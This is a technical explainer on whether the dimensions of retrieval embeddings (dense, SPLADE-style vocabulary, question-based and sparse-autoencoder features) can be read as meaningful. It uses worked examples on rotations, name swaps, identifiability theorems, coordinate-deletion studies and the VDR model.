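# Testing whether the dimensions of retrieval embeddings explain the input

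## Retrieval embeddings and what it would mean to read their dimensions

A retrieval system searches a large collection for the items that best match a query. For example, it might search medical articles for ones that match a patient's question, or photographs for ones that match a caption. In many current systems, a neural network turns each text or image into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the system returns the items whose embeddings are most similar to the query's. Each position in the list is a dimension, and the number at that position is the dimension's activation for that input. A typical embedding has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Most have non-zero activations and none has a name, so a person can't tell from the numbers why the system returned one article rather than another.

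Several research groups have tried to make the dimensions of embeddings readable. Some train models whose dimensions have names from the start, such as the words of a vocabulary. Others split a finished embedding into parts and then look for names for them. Both approaches lead to claims that a given number stands for a particular thing, which are hard to test because nobody has a list of the correct numbers.

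### How embeddings produce a ranking

The standard design is the bi-encoder. One encoder embeds the query, another embeds the target (the text or image that might match it), and neither uses the other's input. The score of a pair is the inner product of the two embeddings, which is the query's activation times the target's activation on each dimension, summed over all dimensions.

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,p)=\sum_i q_i\,p_i$$

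This example uses a photo of a dog on a boat, an embedding with only four dimensions, named *dog*, *boat*, *water* and *guitar*, and a collection of three photos. The numbers are invented.

| | dog | boat | water | guitar | score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query: "a dog on a boat" | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | |
| Photo: dog on a boat | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.12 |
| Photo: dog on a sofa | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 |
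| Photo: guitarist on a boat | 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.43 |

The right photo ranks first. Its score consists of 0.72 from *dog*, 0.30 from *boat* and 0.10 from *water*. The query does not contain the word "water", but the encoder activated it as a related word, which makes it an expansion word. Some systems instead use the cosine, which is the inner product divided by the lengths of the two embeddings, so that a target cannot rank first merely by having large numbers. Here the cosines are 0.97, 0.83 and 0.37, which give the same ranking. The two measures correlate strongly in practice (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025, *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*). *UEmbed* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses both in one model, the cosine for dense embeddings and the inner product for vocabulary embeddings.

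Encoders acquire their numbers through contrastive training. Each step takes a query, a target that matches it (the positive) and some targets that do not (the negatives), and adjusts the encoders so that the positive's score rises relative to the rest. The usual loss is InfoNCE:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(q,p^+)/\tau)}{\sum_{p\in S}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(q,p)/\tau)}$$

Here $S$ contains the positive and the negatives, and $\tau$ is the temperature. Lowering $\tau$ magnifies differences in score. The fraction acts as the probability of picking the right target. With $\tau=1$ the dog on the boat gets 0.46. With $\tau=0.1$ it gets 0.98, so little remains to learn from this query. Negatives that are too easy also give a weak learning signal, according to the survey *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), so the dog on the sofa is a more useful negative than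 a photo of an empty kitchen would be.

This formula doesn't include the names of the dimensions. Training works on whole scores, and a single dimension receives a signal only through the product of its query and target values. *Retrieval-Based Disentangled Representation Learning with Natural Language Supervision* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2022) explains this for embeddings that are mostly zero. If the query and target values on a dimension are both nonzero, training can push them up for a matching pair or down for a mismatched one. If either value is zero, the product is zero and the pair gives no direct signal about that dimension. The dimension named *boat* therefore comes to track boats only if doing so helps to tell matches from mismatches, and if something first tied the dimension to that word.

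Three measures of accuracy recur in this literature. Recall@k is the share of the relevant items that appear among the first k results. MRR@10 is the average over queries of the reciprocal rank, which is one divided by the rank of the first relevant item, or zero if the first ten results contain none. NDCG@10 adds up credit for the relevant items in the first ten, with an item at rank $r$ counting for $1/\log_2(r+1)$, and divides the total by the best that any ordering could reach. It can also give more credit to a highly relevant item than to a moderately relevant one. If the dog on the boat were the only relevant photo and came second, Recall@1 would be 0, Recall@10 would be 1, the reciprocal rank would be 0.5 and NDCG@10 would be about 0.63. The same system can score very differently on these measures. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (Park, Kim and Ko, 2025) reports a Recall@1000 of 0.986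 and an MRR@10 of 0.411 for the dense retriever SimLM on MS MARCO, a collection of about 8.8 million web passages.

### The dimensions people try to read

Raw dense coordinates are the hardest to interpret. *LDIR* (Wang, Shen and Huang, 2025) illustrates them as lists of 768 to 4,096 values, such as 0.71 and −0.03, and marks them as uninterpretable. One common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction that overlaps with others. A single coordinate would then contribute to representing many concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active on both cellphones and rulers.

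A vocabulary embedding has one dimension for each token, meaning a word or word piece. The best-known family of such models is SPLADE. At each position $i$ of the input, the network produces an internal vector $h_i$. SPLADE compares that vector with the vector $e_t$ of every token $t$ in the vocabulary, and keeps the strongest response across positions:

$$w_t=\max_i\,\log\bigl(1+\mathrm{ReLU}(h_i^\top e_t)\bigr)$$

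ReLU sets negative values to zero, the logarithm shrinks large ones, and a penalty during training keeps the values for most vocabulary entries at zero. Zhou and colleagues' VDR system produces such embeddings for photographs as well as texts.

In some embeddings, each dimension is named by a yes/no question and holds the answer. Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, give the example "A study shows that exercise is good for health." If the three questions are whether the text is about health, whether it is about politics and whether it describes research, its embedding is [1, 0, 1]. Real systems of this type need around ten thousand questions. Wang and colleagues use only 200 to 500 dimensions, each of which holds the similarity of the input to one fixed anchor text. For the photo of the dog, an anchor might be "Fishing boats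 leave the harbour at dawn". A value of 0.6 would mean that the photo is fairly similar to that sentence, but would not show in which respect. Wang and colleagues rate their embeddings as less interpretable than question embeddings.

With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers start from a finished dense embedding $x$ of $d$ numbers and rewrite it as a code $z$ of many more numbers, $m$, nearly all of them zero. Each dimension of the code is a feature. In the version of Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, who worked on medical search, the encoder and the decoder are

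$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\bigl(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x-b_{\mathrm{pre}})+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\bigr),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z+b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, and a ReLU sets any remaining negative values to zero. The decoder rebuilds the embedding as a weighted sum of feature directions, where column $j$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $z_j$ is its weight. For the photo of the dog, $\hat{x}$ might be 0.9 times a dog direction plus 0.6 times a boat direction plus 0.5 times a water direction, plus the constant $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$. Other versions replace TopK with a sparsity penalty $\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$, the sum of the activations times a constant, as in *Latent Terms* (2026). Bouchacourt and Brison add an InfoNCE term on the sparse codes so that the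 codes rank documents well.

Features do not come with names, so researchers usually collect the texts on which a feature is most active and have a language model describe what the texts share. Park and colleagues did this for SimLM. After an adjustment for how rare each feature is, a passage about prices in the 1960s activated the feature labeled "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960" most strongly, at 5.80, and "1960s-70s cultural and fashion evolution" at 1.58.

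Some evidence suggests that features are easier to name than raw coordinates. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* scores a dimension by how similar the images that activate it are to one another. In CLIP, a model that embeds images and captions in one space, the best raw neuron scored 0.01 in every layer examined. For one of the two SAE types tried, the best feature scored between 0.57 and 0.73 in SAEs with no more features than the layer had neurons. These scores are only for the best dimensions, so they are little guide to the average one.

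When a tokenizer or a list of questions names the dimensions in advance, the values may not match the names. An SAE learns the values first and its dimensions are described afterwards, so the error may instead be in the description.

### Content, presence and use

"This dimension explains the input" can mean at least three things. The content claim is that the dimension has a stable content that a person can name. For example, across many inputs it is active on boats and on little else. The presence claim is that the dimension's activation on this particular input correctly indicates whether that content is there. The use claim is that the retrieval score for this query and this target depends on the dimension. Faithfulness, a common term in work on explanation, concerns use, because a faithful explanation must reflect what the model's score depends on and not just sound right.

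Each claim can hold while the other two fail. Suppose the *guitar* dimension is active on guitars throughout a large collection and on almost nothing else, but has the value 0.3 on the photo of the dog because the boat's rigging looks like strings. The dimension has a stable content, but its value for this photo is wrong. That value also doesn't affect the score, because the query's value on this dimension is 0 and so the product is 0.

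Presence can also hold alone, in which case the label is right by luck. Suppose the dimension *water* is active on water, blue curtains and wedding dresses, so no single name covers it. The photo does show water, and the value 0.5 fits the label. If the expansion word is removed from the query, leaving only *dog* and *boat*, the score no longer depends on *water*. Yet anyone who checked the label against this one photo would call the dimension readable.

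A dimension can be useful for retrieval without having a clear meaning. Suppose the *guitar* dimension is active on unrelated photos. Its value is 0.4 on the dog photo and 0.5 on the query, though neither contains a guitar. The product, 0.20, raises the score from 1.12 to 1.32. If the dimension is zero for the competing photos, it helps retrieve the right one.

Real systems come close to this last case. SPLADE sometimes activates tokens with no visible relation to the input, which researchers call "wacky weights". *Understanding Wacky Weights* (Polyakov, Scells and Eickhoff, 2026) recounts an example from earlier work by Mackenzie and colleagues, in which the model gave the query "androgen receptor define" a weight of 70 for "is", 56 for "the" and 68 for a comma. Polyakov and colleagues found that such tokens contribute to accuracy on the kind of data the model trained on. The comma dimension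 may have some stable content that nobody has yet named, but its label does not help a reader understand this query.

Bouchacourt and Brison give a milder example. Their query, "What is the impact of kidney stones on quality of life?", activates features described as "quality of life" (0.581) and "kidney stones" (0.502). It also activates "pandemic impact" (0.226), although it doesn't mention a pandemic. The top-ranked passage has 0.139 on the same feature, so the product, about 0.03, counts toward its score. Perhaps the feature responds to the impact of illness in general, in which case the description is too narrow and a better one would make the interpretation correct.

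A yes-or-no question can define exactly what an embedding dimension means and still leave doubt about whether a given text has that property. *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (2024) introduces its method with the sentence "Apple is a technology company." and the question "Is the article about AI?" The language model answers yes, but a reader might well have answered no.

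A dimension can be active without being used in retrieval. *Learning to Select* (2026) reports that dense retrieval works about as well, and often better, with only 20–40% of the coordinates, chosen separately for each query. Many raw coordinates are therefore non-zero but not needed. *Xetrieval* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into its method by first describing what individual features mean and then separately relating them to the score of a query–document pair.

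An explanation that uses SAEs also has to specify which score it explains. Bouchacourt and Brison rank documents by the cosine of the sparse codes, so each feature's product is a definite part of the score. Cai and colleagues set out to explain the score of the original dense embeddings, which is harder to divide among features. An SAE has more features than the embedding has dimensions, so the feature directions cannot all be perpendicular, and the inner product of two rebuilt embeddings includes terms that pair one feature of the query with a different feature of the document. A feature that is active in only the query or only the document can therefore still affect the dense score.

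### Why there is no answer key

In some artificial settings, we know in advance what a dimension should contain. Researchers on disentanglement, the attempt to make each dimension capture one underlying factor of the data, generate images from a known list of factors, such as the shape of an object. Zhang, Prokhorov and Shareghi (2021) did the same with sentences in *Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement of Text*. They combined 10 years, 40 names, 20 occupations and 30 cities in three templates to produce 720,000 sentences about who held what job, where and when. Because the four factors are known for every sentence, a program can check whether changing the city changes only one dimension.

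Even then, the scoring is disputed. Zhang and colleagues constructed an ideal representation of a toy dataset, with one dimension for each factor, and scored it with six published metrics. It received the full 100 points on three of them and about 81, 66 and 5 on the others. When they spread each factor over two dimensions, still without mixing factors, the score of 81 dropped to 6. The metrics are based on different ideas of what makes a representation readable. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) also reports that they do not always agree.

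When the true factors are unknown, even a perfect description of the data's distribution is not enough to identify them. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that any set of two or more independent factors can be mixed together in infinitely many ways that leave their distribution unchanged. For example, rotating the axes of two independent normal variables of equal variance by 45 degrees gives two independent normal variables of the same variance, each a mixture of the old ones. The data look the same in both descriptions, so a method that works from the data alone cannot tell which axes were the original. In practice, after training more than 12,000 models, Locatello and colleagues found no way to pick out the good ones without access to the true factors. The theorem covers unsupervised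 learning, whereas retrieval models are trained on queries that someone has paired with their targets, but these pairs label whole items rather than individual dimensions.

SAEs have been tested in the same way. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial embeddings of 100 numbers from 3,200 known feature directions, about 20 of them active at a time, and trained four types of SAE to recover the directions. In the more realistic condition, where some features were far more common than others, all four types reconstructed the data fairly well, explaining 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. On real data, where the true features are unknown, an experimenter could have measured only the 71%. Larger artificial testbeds now exist, such as *SynthSAEBench* (2026),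 one version of which has 16,384 known features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) notes that one can check whether a metric tracks the true quality of an SAE only with synthetic data.

Real texts and photos are not generated from such a list. The photo of the dog on the boat could be described with *dog*, *boat* and *water*, or equally well with "spaniel", "harbour", "holiday" and "wet", and no fact about the photo makes either list the correct one. Choosing a vocabulary or a set of questions fixes the dimensions by convention, but leaves open what values they should have. For example, it is unclear whether *water* should be 0.5 or 0.1 when the sea fills a corner of the frame, or whether "summer" should be above zero. The values of question embeddings can be compared with the answers of the language model that labelled the training texts, but those answers can also be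 wrong.

Zhou and colleagues dealt with this by dividing their evaluation in two. The external part tests whether the embedding of a description finds the item it describes in a large pool. Benchmarks can measure this because they record which caption belongs to which photo. The internal part tests whether the embedding's values explain the input. They had no ground truth for this, so they relied on indirect evidence. They measured retrieval accuracy with plain-word queries, which are represented only by the tokens they contain, and for images they added case studies and human assessments. The plain-word accuracy is a proxy for readability, which cannot be computed directly.

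The example passes the external test if the picture of the dog on the boat ranks first. The internal test is whether 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0 reasonably describe the picture, which covers content and presence together. Neither test establishes use, because the ranking depends on all the dimensions at once and a sensible-looking list of values doesn't show which of them mattered. To find out what *water* contributes to the ranking, someone has to change its value and recompute the scores.

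## Why retrieval accuracy does not settle what a dimension means

Embeddings affect a retriever's accuracy only through the scores of query–target pairs. If every number in every embedding changes but the scores stay the same, the rankings stay the same, and so do Recall@k, MRR@10 and NDCG@10. Such changes are possible for any bi-encoder that scores pairs by inner product or cosine. Many different sets of numbers can therefore give the same high accuracy, and at most a few of those sets could match a given list of names for the dimensions.

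### Turning the axes

A rotation turns all vectors about the origin by the same angle without stretching them. In matrix form, it is a matrix $R$ with $R^\top R=I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Applying $R$ to both the query and the target gives

$$(Rq)\cdot(Rp)=q^\top R^\top R\,p=q^\top p=q\cdot p$$

Lengths survive in the same way, so cosines do too.

The query $q=(1,0)$ and the target $p=(0.6,0.8)$ have a score of $1\times0.6+0\times0.8=0.6$. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees moves the query to about (0.71, 0.71) and the target to about (−0.14, 0.99). The score is still about −0.1 + 0.7 = 0.6. If the two dimensions were named *boat* and *water*, the query would be purely about boats before the rotation, and the whole score would come from *boat*. After the rotation, the query would be equally about boats and water, and *boat* would lower the score slightly.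 So the rotation changes the activations and each dimension's share of the score.

Training can produce the rotated embeddings as easily as the original ones. An encoder typically ends by multiplying an internal vector by a matrix, and multiplying that matrix by $R$ gives another encoder of the same size. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, proved that every unconstrained loss that depends only on the similarities or distances between pairs of embeddings, including InfoNCE, is unchanged by this rotation. Embeddings are also rotated after training. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) lists random rotation among the standard ways to process finished embeddings for compression without retraining the model. The optimizer or the network's design may still favour some axes over others, but retrieval accuracy would be the same if they did not.

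The inner product allows even more freedom, because the query and the target can change in opposite ways. If $D$ is a diagonal matrix that scales each dimension by its own nonzero factor, then $(Dq)\cdot(D^{-1}p)=q\cdot p$. In the example, doubling the query's first dimension and halving its second gives (2, 0), and the opposite change to the target gives (0.3, 1.6). The inner product is still 0.6, but the cosine drops from 0.6 to 0.18.

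Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied this freedom in simple linear models that recommend items to users, where it depends on the penalty used in training. If the penalty applies to the product of the two sets of embeddings, any $D$ gives an equally good solution, and for one choice of $D$ in the largest version of the model, every item has a cosine of zero with every other item. If the penalty applies to each set separately, the stretching is fixed. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replied that the problem disappears when training keeps every embedding at length one, as CLIP's does, because a stretched embedding would no longer have that length. That is correct, but it doesn't help someone who wants to read the dimensions, because the embeddings can still be rotated. Steck and colleagues call rotations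 irrelevant because they don't change cosines. Bouhsine counts it as a merit of the unit sphere that "no direction in embedding space is a priori privileged", which includes the directions of the coordinate axes.

### Swapping the names

The values in a vocabulary embedding can't be negative, which rules out the 45-degree rotation because it produced a value of −0.14. But the words that name the dimensions can still be swapped without changing retrieval accuracy.

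Return to the photo of the dog on the boat, and exchange the names *boat* and *guitar* in every query and every photo. The query "a dog on a boat" now has 0.5 on *guitar*, the photo has 0.6 on *guitar*, and their product is still 0.30. The photo's total is still 1.12 and it still ranks first. One could also double all the queries' values on *guitar* and halve the photos' values. In general, if $P$ is a matrix that reorders the dimensions and $D$ has only positive factors, then

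$$(PDq)\cdot(PD^{-1}p)=q\cdot p$$

and no value turns negative.

The same holds for a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. A perfect retriever would stay perfect if someone shuffled the tokens among its dimensions until every word was wrong. Each dimension would still have stable content, and the score would still depend on it, but a person who read the words would learn nothing true about the input. At least one trained model has in fact retrieved well with words unrelated to its input.

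### What can fix the axes and what can fix the names

A method cannot rule out these alternatives using only the scores of freely learned pairs. Some constraints determine which directions serve as the axes but do not determine what each axis should be called.

| Constraint | Axes | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of length one | Not fixed: every rotation remains | Not fixed |
| Non-negative values | Fixed under certain conditions, except for order and scale | Not fixed |
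| Sparsity penalty | Some axes favoured, in any order | Not fixed |
| Weights that start from a word-prediction layer | Set at the start of training | Set at the start, free to drift |
| Query words fixed from outside | Fixed for the words that queries use | Fixed for most of those words |

A sparsity penalty is higher for some rotations than for others. In the two-dimensional example, the absolute values of the query and the target add up to 2.4 before the rotation and about 2.55 after it, so a penalty on that sum is lower for the original axes. Swapping the two names leaves the sum at 2.4.

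SPLADE takes the names of its dimensions from the word-prediction layer of a language model. That model learned to fill in missing words, so predicting "guitar" where the text has "boat" raised its loss. The dimension *boat* therefore already has something to do with boats when retrieval training begins. However, the contrastive loss has no term that preserves this link. If the query and target encoders both change what the dimension represents in the same way, retrieval scores need not fall.

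Dense embeddings can also keep some connection to these names. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) applies a language model's word-prediction matrix to text embeddings and lists the tokens with the strongest response. Some of these tokens are literally connected to the input text, although very common tokens also appear until a filter suppresses them. The names come from the matrix, and the coordinates have none of their own. Rotating the embeddings but not the matrix would leave retrieval unchanged but make the token lists meaningless.

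The strongest of the five constraints is to set the query's word values independently of the target encoder. For example, the query "a dog on a boat" could always have 1 on *dog*, 1 on *boat* and 0 elsewhere. With the original photo embeddings, the dog on the boat scores 1.5, the dog on the sofa 0.9 and the guitarist on the boat 0.7. Swapping the *boat* and *guitar* values in the photo embeddings gives all three a score of 0.9, so the scores no longer identify the right photo. Training on such queries penalises the swap, and a test with plain-word queries can detect it. But the constraint applies only to words that occur in the queries, and two words that always occur together could still be swapped without changing any score.

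### What the theorems assume

Locatello and colleagues proved that data alone cannot reveal the true factors, assuming only that these factors are independent and vary continuously. Their proof constructs alternative factors that all change when any one true factor changes. It does not depend on the rotational symmetry of the normal distribution, and works for uniform distributions too. They stress that assumptions about the data and the method can still make recovery possible. In their experiments, the choice of training objective explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. The objective and the strength of its penalty together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed.

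Identifiability theorems give assumptions that are enough to determine a representation. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of identifiability. A method is statistically identifiable if every optimal training run gives the same representation, apart from some simple change such as a rotation. It is structurally identifiable if the representation also matches the factors that generated the data. Statistical identifiability is not enough to make dimensions readable, because independent runs can agree on axes that no person could name.

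For ordinary training, the theorems do not determine the axes. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, showed that a large family of models is identifiable up to a linear transformation, which includes any rotation or stretching. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann et al., 2021) narrows this to rotations and reflections for InfoNCE, but it assumes that matching items differ equally in all directions of the space of true factors. Nelson and colleagues point out that nobody can check this assumption without knowing the true factors.

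The differences between matching items can reveal the axes if they are not the same in all directions. *Towards a Unified Framework of Contrastive Learning for Disentangled Representations* (2023) proves that contrastive learning can recover the true factors up to their order, scale and sign. One form of the theorem allows any positive exponent in the assumed distribution except 2, which corresponds to ordinary squared distance, a quantity that rotations preserve.

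*Identifiable Contrastive Learning with Automatic Feature Importance Discovery* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2023) adds a diagonal matrix $S$ of learned importances to the score, so that the score of two embeddings $z$ and $z'$ is $z^\top S z'$, and trains the dimensions to be uncorrelated and of equal size. Rotating both embeddings by $R$ gives the score $z^\top R^\top S R z'$, which is generally different. If all the importances differ, only the sign of each dimension remains free. If two are equal, the axes can still rotate within the plane of those two dimensions. The paper's theorem also assumes a network flexible enough to reach the optimum.

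This method fixes the axes as singular vectors, the directions that account for most of the structure in a table of which items match. In its tests on photographs, the images that most strongly activated an important dimension tended to resemble each other, and this tendency was weaker for unimportant dimensions. Yet Wang and colleagues, a group that includes all three researchers who developed the importance method, wrote a few months later that such vectors lack a clear meaning because they mix positive and negative values. Axes can therefore be uniquely determined and still be hard to interpret.

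One proposal is to add a ReLU to the end of the encoder so that no value is negative. This can help because it limits how the embeddings can be rotated. For example, if two inputs have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), a rotation that keeps all four numbers non-negative can at most swap the axes. The supporting theorem assumes that every input belongs to one or more hidden classes, that matching items are drawn independently from the same class, and that each class has at least one input that belongs to no other class. Under these assumptions, the best solution is unique except for the order and scale of the dimensions, and each dimension is proportional to the probability that the input belongs to a particular class. Because the order can vary, the theorem doesn't identify which class each dimension stands for.

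The condition of one pure example per class is hard to meet for text. It is hard to imagine a passage that is only about kidney stones, since it will also have a length, a tone and a date. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on photographs, the non-negative features were better separated, but the improvement was uneven. On a measure of how much information about the input each feature contains that the others do not, the top ten non-negative features scored 5.93, against 0.79 for ordinary contrastive training. Averaged over all features, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.48 and 0.47.

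Independent component analysis (ICA) chooses the axes after training by searching for a rotation that makes the coordinates as independent as possible. This fails when the factors are normally distributed, because they can be just as independent after a rotation. Nelson and colleagues proved that ICA can leave only the order and sign of the dimensions undetermined. Their second result, that these dimensions match the true factors, also assumes that the factors are independent, that the process generating the data roughly preserves distances, and that the model reconstructs its input perfectly. A bi-encoder does not reconstruct its input, so the second result does not apply to it.

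Nelson and colleagues also measured how much ICA reduces the mismatch between models trained separately on the same data. For two small language models, the mismatch was 0.219 after pairing up the original coordinates and 0.150 after the best possible rotation. ICA reduced it to 0.202, which is 25% of the possible improvement. It achieved 40% for a pair of image classifiers and 59% for a pair of models that reconstruct partly hidden inputs. ICA therefore finds some of the shared structure, but its coordinates still differ considerably between separately trained models.

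ICA can find directions in text embeddings that are not visible in the raw coordinates. In *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) applied it to 25 embedding models and compared the embeddings of paired texts. When they paired English sentences with their French translations, a single component in one multilingual model accounted for an unusually large part of the difference, and it presumably represented language. Models tended to do better on a question-answering retrieval task when the difference was concentrated in fewer components (a rank correlation of 0.81), but the correlation was only 0.18 on a summarisation task. These results used 32 components per model. With more, either no clear component appeared or the calculation did not converge. Because ICA does not label its components, Myntti and colleagues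 interpreted each one by looking up the words most strongly associated with it.

### Deleting coordinates

If each coordinate of a dense embedding held something essential, deleting many of them should ruin retrieval. Takeshita et al. (2025) tested this on six text encoders in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*. They deleted a random half of the coordinates in each of ten trials and measured NDCG@10 on up to 14 retrieval datasets. In a separate test on smaller versions of the datasets, they deleted one coordinate at a time and counted how often accuracy rose.

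| Encoder | Coordinates | NDCG@10 kept after deleting a random half | Coordinates whose deletion raised NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 768 | 97.7% | 595 |
| Contriever | 768 | 87.3% | 498 |
| E5-large | 1,024 | 95.9% | 308 |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 99.6% | 2,652 |
| Paraphrase-MiniLM | 384 | 94.6% | 117 |
| Sentence-T5 | 768 | 95.9% | 204 |

Contriever lost 12.7%, more than the "less than 10%" stated in the paper's summary, but the other losses were small. The ten random choices of coordinates gave similar results, so the choice mattered little.

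Takeshita and colleagues tested three known properties of embeddings as possible causes: they crowd into a narrow cone, their coordinates are correlated, and a few coordinates have extreme values. None explained the result well. They suggest that random deletion removes both harmful and helpful coordinates, so the effects largely cancel. Their counts of harmful and helpful coordinates fit this explanation, but deleting a single coordinate has a tiny effect. For E5-large, it changed NDCG@10 by a few thousandths at most, so some of the "harmful" coordinates may only appear harmful by chance. No coordinate was harmful on all 13 of the smaller datasets.

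Sampling explains much of the result without any harmful coordinates. If $m$ of $d$ coordinates remain, chosen at random, the expected score of a pair is

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{i\in \text{kept}}q_ip_i\Bigr]=\frac{m}{d}\,q\cdot p$$

Every score shrinks by the same factor on average, so the ranking changes only through chance variation around that average. This variation is small when hundreds of coordinates each contribute a little. Embeddings also seem to have more dimensions than retrieval needs. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of retrieval, that the number of dimensions needed for the best possible embeddings grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

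Later work found the same robustness in newer models. *To MRL or not to MRL* (Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues, 2026) deleted the last coordinates instead of random ones. It compared ordinary encoders with encoders trained by Matryoshka learning, which applies the training loss to the first 64 coordinates, the first 128 and so on, so that shortened embeddings still work. Ordinary encoders held up about as well as Matryoshka encoders until roughly 80% of the coordinates were gone. Matryoshka training breaks some of the rotational symmetry, since it matters which coordinates come first. But a rotation within the first 64 coordinates leaves all of its losses unchanged, so the training does not determine what any one of those coordinates means. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that some models could sort texts into categories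 almost as well with 8 coordinates as with thousands, but that heavy shortening hurt retrieval more.

These experiments show that dense retrieval rarely depends on any particular coordinate, so good accuracy is not evidence that each coordinate has its own function. But a coordinate can be meaningful even if retrieval doesn't depend on it. In the example of the dog on the boat, *water* has a clear meaning and a sensible value, yet deleting it lowers the three scores to 1.02, 0.72 and 0.35 without changing the ranking. Averages can also hide coordinates that matter for only a few queries, which is consistent with *Learning to Select* successfully choosing coordinates for each query.

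Some directions affect retrieval much more than others, but they need not be coordinates. *SkillRep* (2026), which studied how AI agents retrieve written skills, removed directions from the document embeddings. Removing four random directions changed MRR@10 from 63.31 by only 0.01 points, while removing the four strongest singular directions raised it by 2.46 points, probably because they held what most documents have in common. Single coordinates occasionally stand out too. In E5-Mistral, 32 coordinates had extreme average values, and deleting them gave an NDCG@10 of 0.651, compared with 0.626 for deleting 32 others.

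Deleting dimensions at random harms retrieval more when they carry separate content. Wang and colleagues kept a random 512 of 2,048 dimensions for image retrieval. With ordinary contrastive training, the average precision of the top ten results fell from 10.9% to 10.0%. With non-negative features, it fell from 14.2% to 8.2%, but it stayed at 14.2% when they instead kept the 512 dimensions with the highest average activation. Each dimension in the non-negative model was active on few images, so a random choice was likely to miss the ones needed to represent a given image. This suggests that the model's dimensions are not arbitrary, but the retrieval results would be the same if every dimension were labeled incorrectly.

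## Retrieval with plain lists of words as an indirect test

Zhou and colleagues trained the target encoder of VDR (Vocabulary Disentangled Retrieval) partly on queries that were bare lists of words, which fix the query's values from outside the model. They then measured how well the encoder retrieves when every query is such a list. High accuracy would suggest that a target's value on *boat* tends to be large when people would use the word "boat" to ask for it.

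### How VDR computes an embedding

VDR takes its dimensions from the vocabulary of the language model BERT, which has 29,522 tokens after unused entries are removed. A spelling checker accepted more than 20,000 of them, so most dimensions are named after real words. Others are named after fragments of words. For example, the tokenizer splits "giraffe" into "gi", "##raf" and "##fe", so no single dimension stands for giraffes.

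An encoder first turns the input into a series of internal vectors, one for each token of a text or one for each of 49 square patches of an image. A linear layer computes how strongly each vector responds to every token in the vocabulary. A function called elu1p then makes each response $u$ positive:

$$\mathrm{elu1p}(u)=\begin{cases}u+1 & \text{if } u\ge 0\\ e^{u} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

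As in SPLADE, only the largest response to each token counts, a step called max pooling. One patch of the dog photo might supply the value for *dog* and another the value for *boat*. The result is a list of 29,522 positive numbers, $V(x)$, which Zhou and colleagues call the weighting function. A gate $G(x)$, which is a list of ones and zeros, then decides which of them survive:

$$E(x)=V(x)\odot G(x)$$

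The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication position by position. The gate is 1 for the $k$ largest values and for every token that occurs in the input, and 0 elsewhere. An image contains no tokens, so the gate keeps only its $k$ largest values. Zhou and colleagues set $k$ to 768 for text and 512 for images, the lengths of the dense embeddings they compared VDR with.

SPLADE has no such gate, because its ReLU already sets many values to zero. That works when the encoder starts from a language model. VDR's image encoder starts from random weights, and with a ReLU the number of active tokens could be far too high or too low. Keeping the top $k$ sets the number in advance.

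### Training with two kinds of query

A text encoder gets the names of its dimensions from BERT's word-prediction layer, and VDR depends heavily on this starting point. When Zhou and colleagues replaced that layer with random numbers on the passage side, the model scored 0.2 NDCG@10 after five passes through the training data, compared with 43.7 for the normal version. BERT with no retrieval training scored 20.1. So half a million training questions were not enough for the model to learn which dimension belongs to which word.

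An image encoder starts with no learned link between its output values and the words they are assigned to, so its value on *boat* is initially unrelated to boats. If that value happens to be large for a photo of a kitchen, and the encoded caption happens to activate *boat* as an expansion word, training on this matching pair can push both values higher and make the error worse.

VDR's loss therefore has two parts. In both, a contrastive loss like InfoNCE picks the right target for each query out of the batch, and also the right query for each target. One part uses the learned query embedding, with its weights and expansion words. The other replaces the query by the set $T(q)$ of tokens it contains, so that the score is

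$$\mathrm{sim}(q,p)=\sum_{i\in T(q)}V_p(p)_i$$

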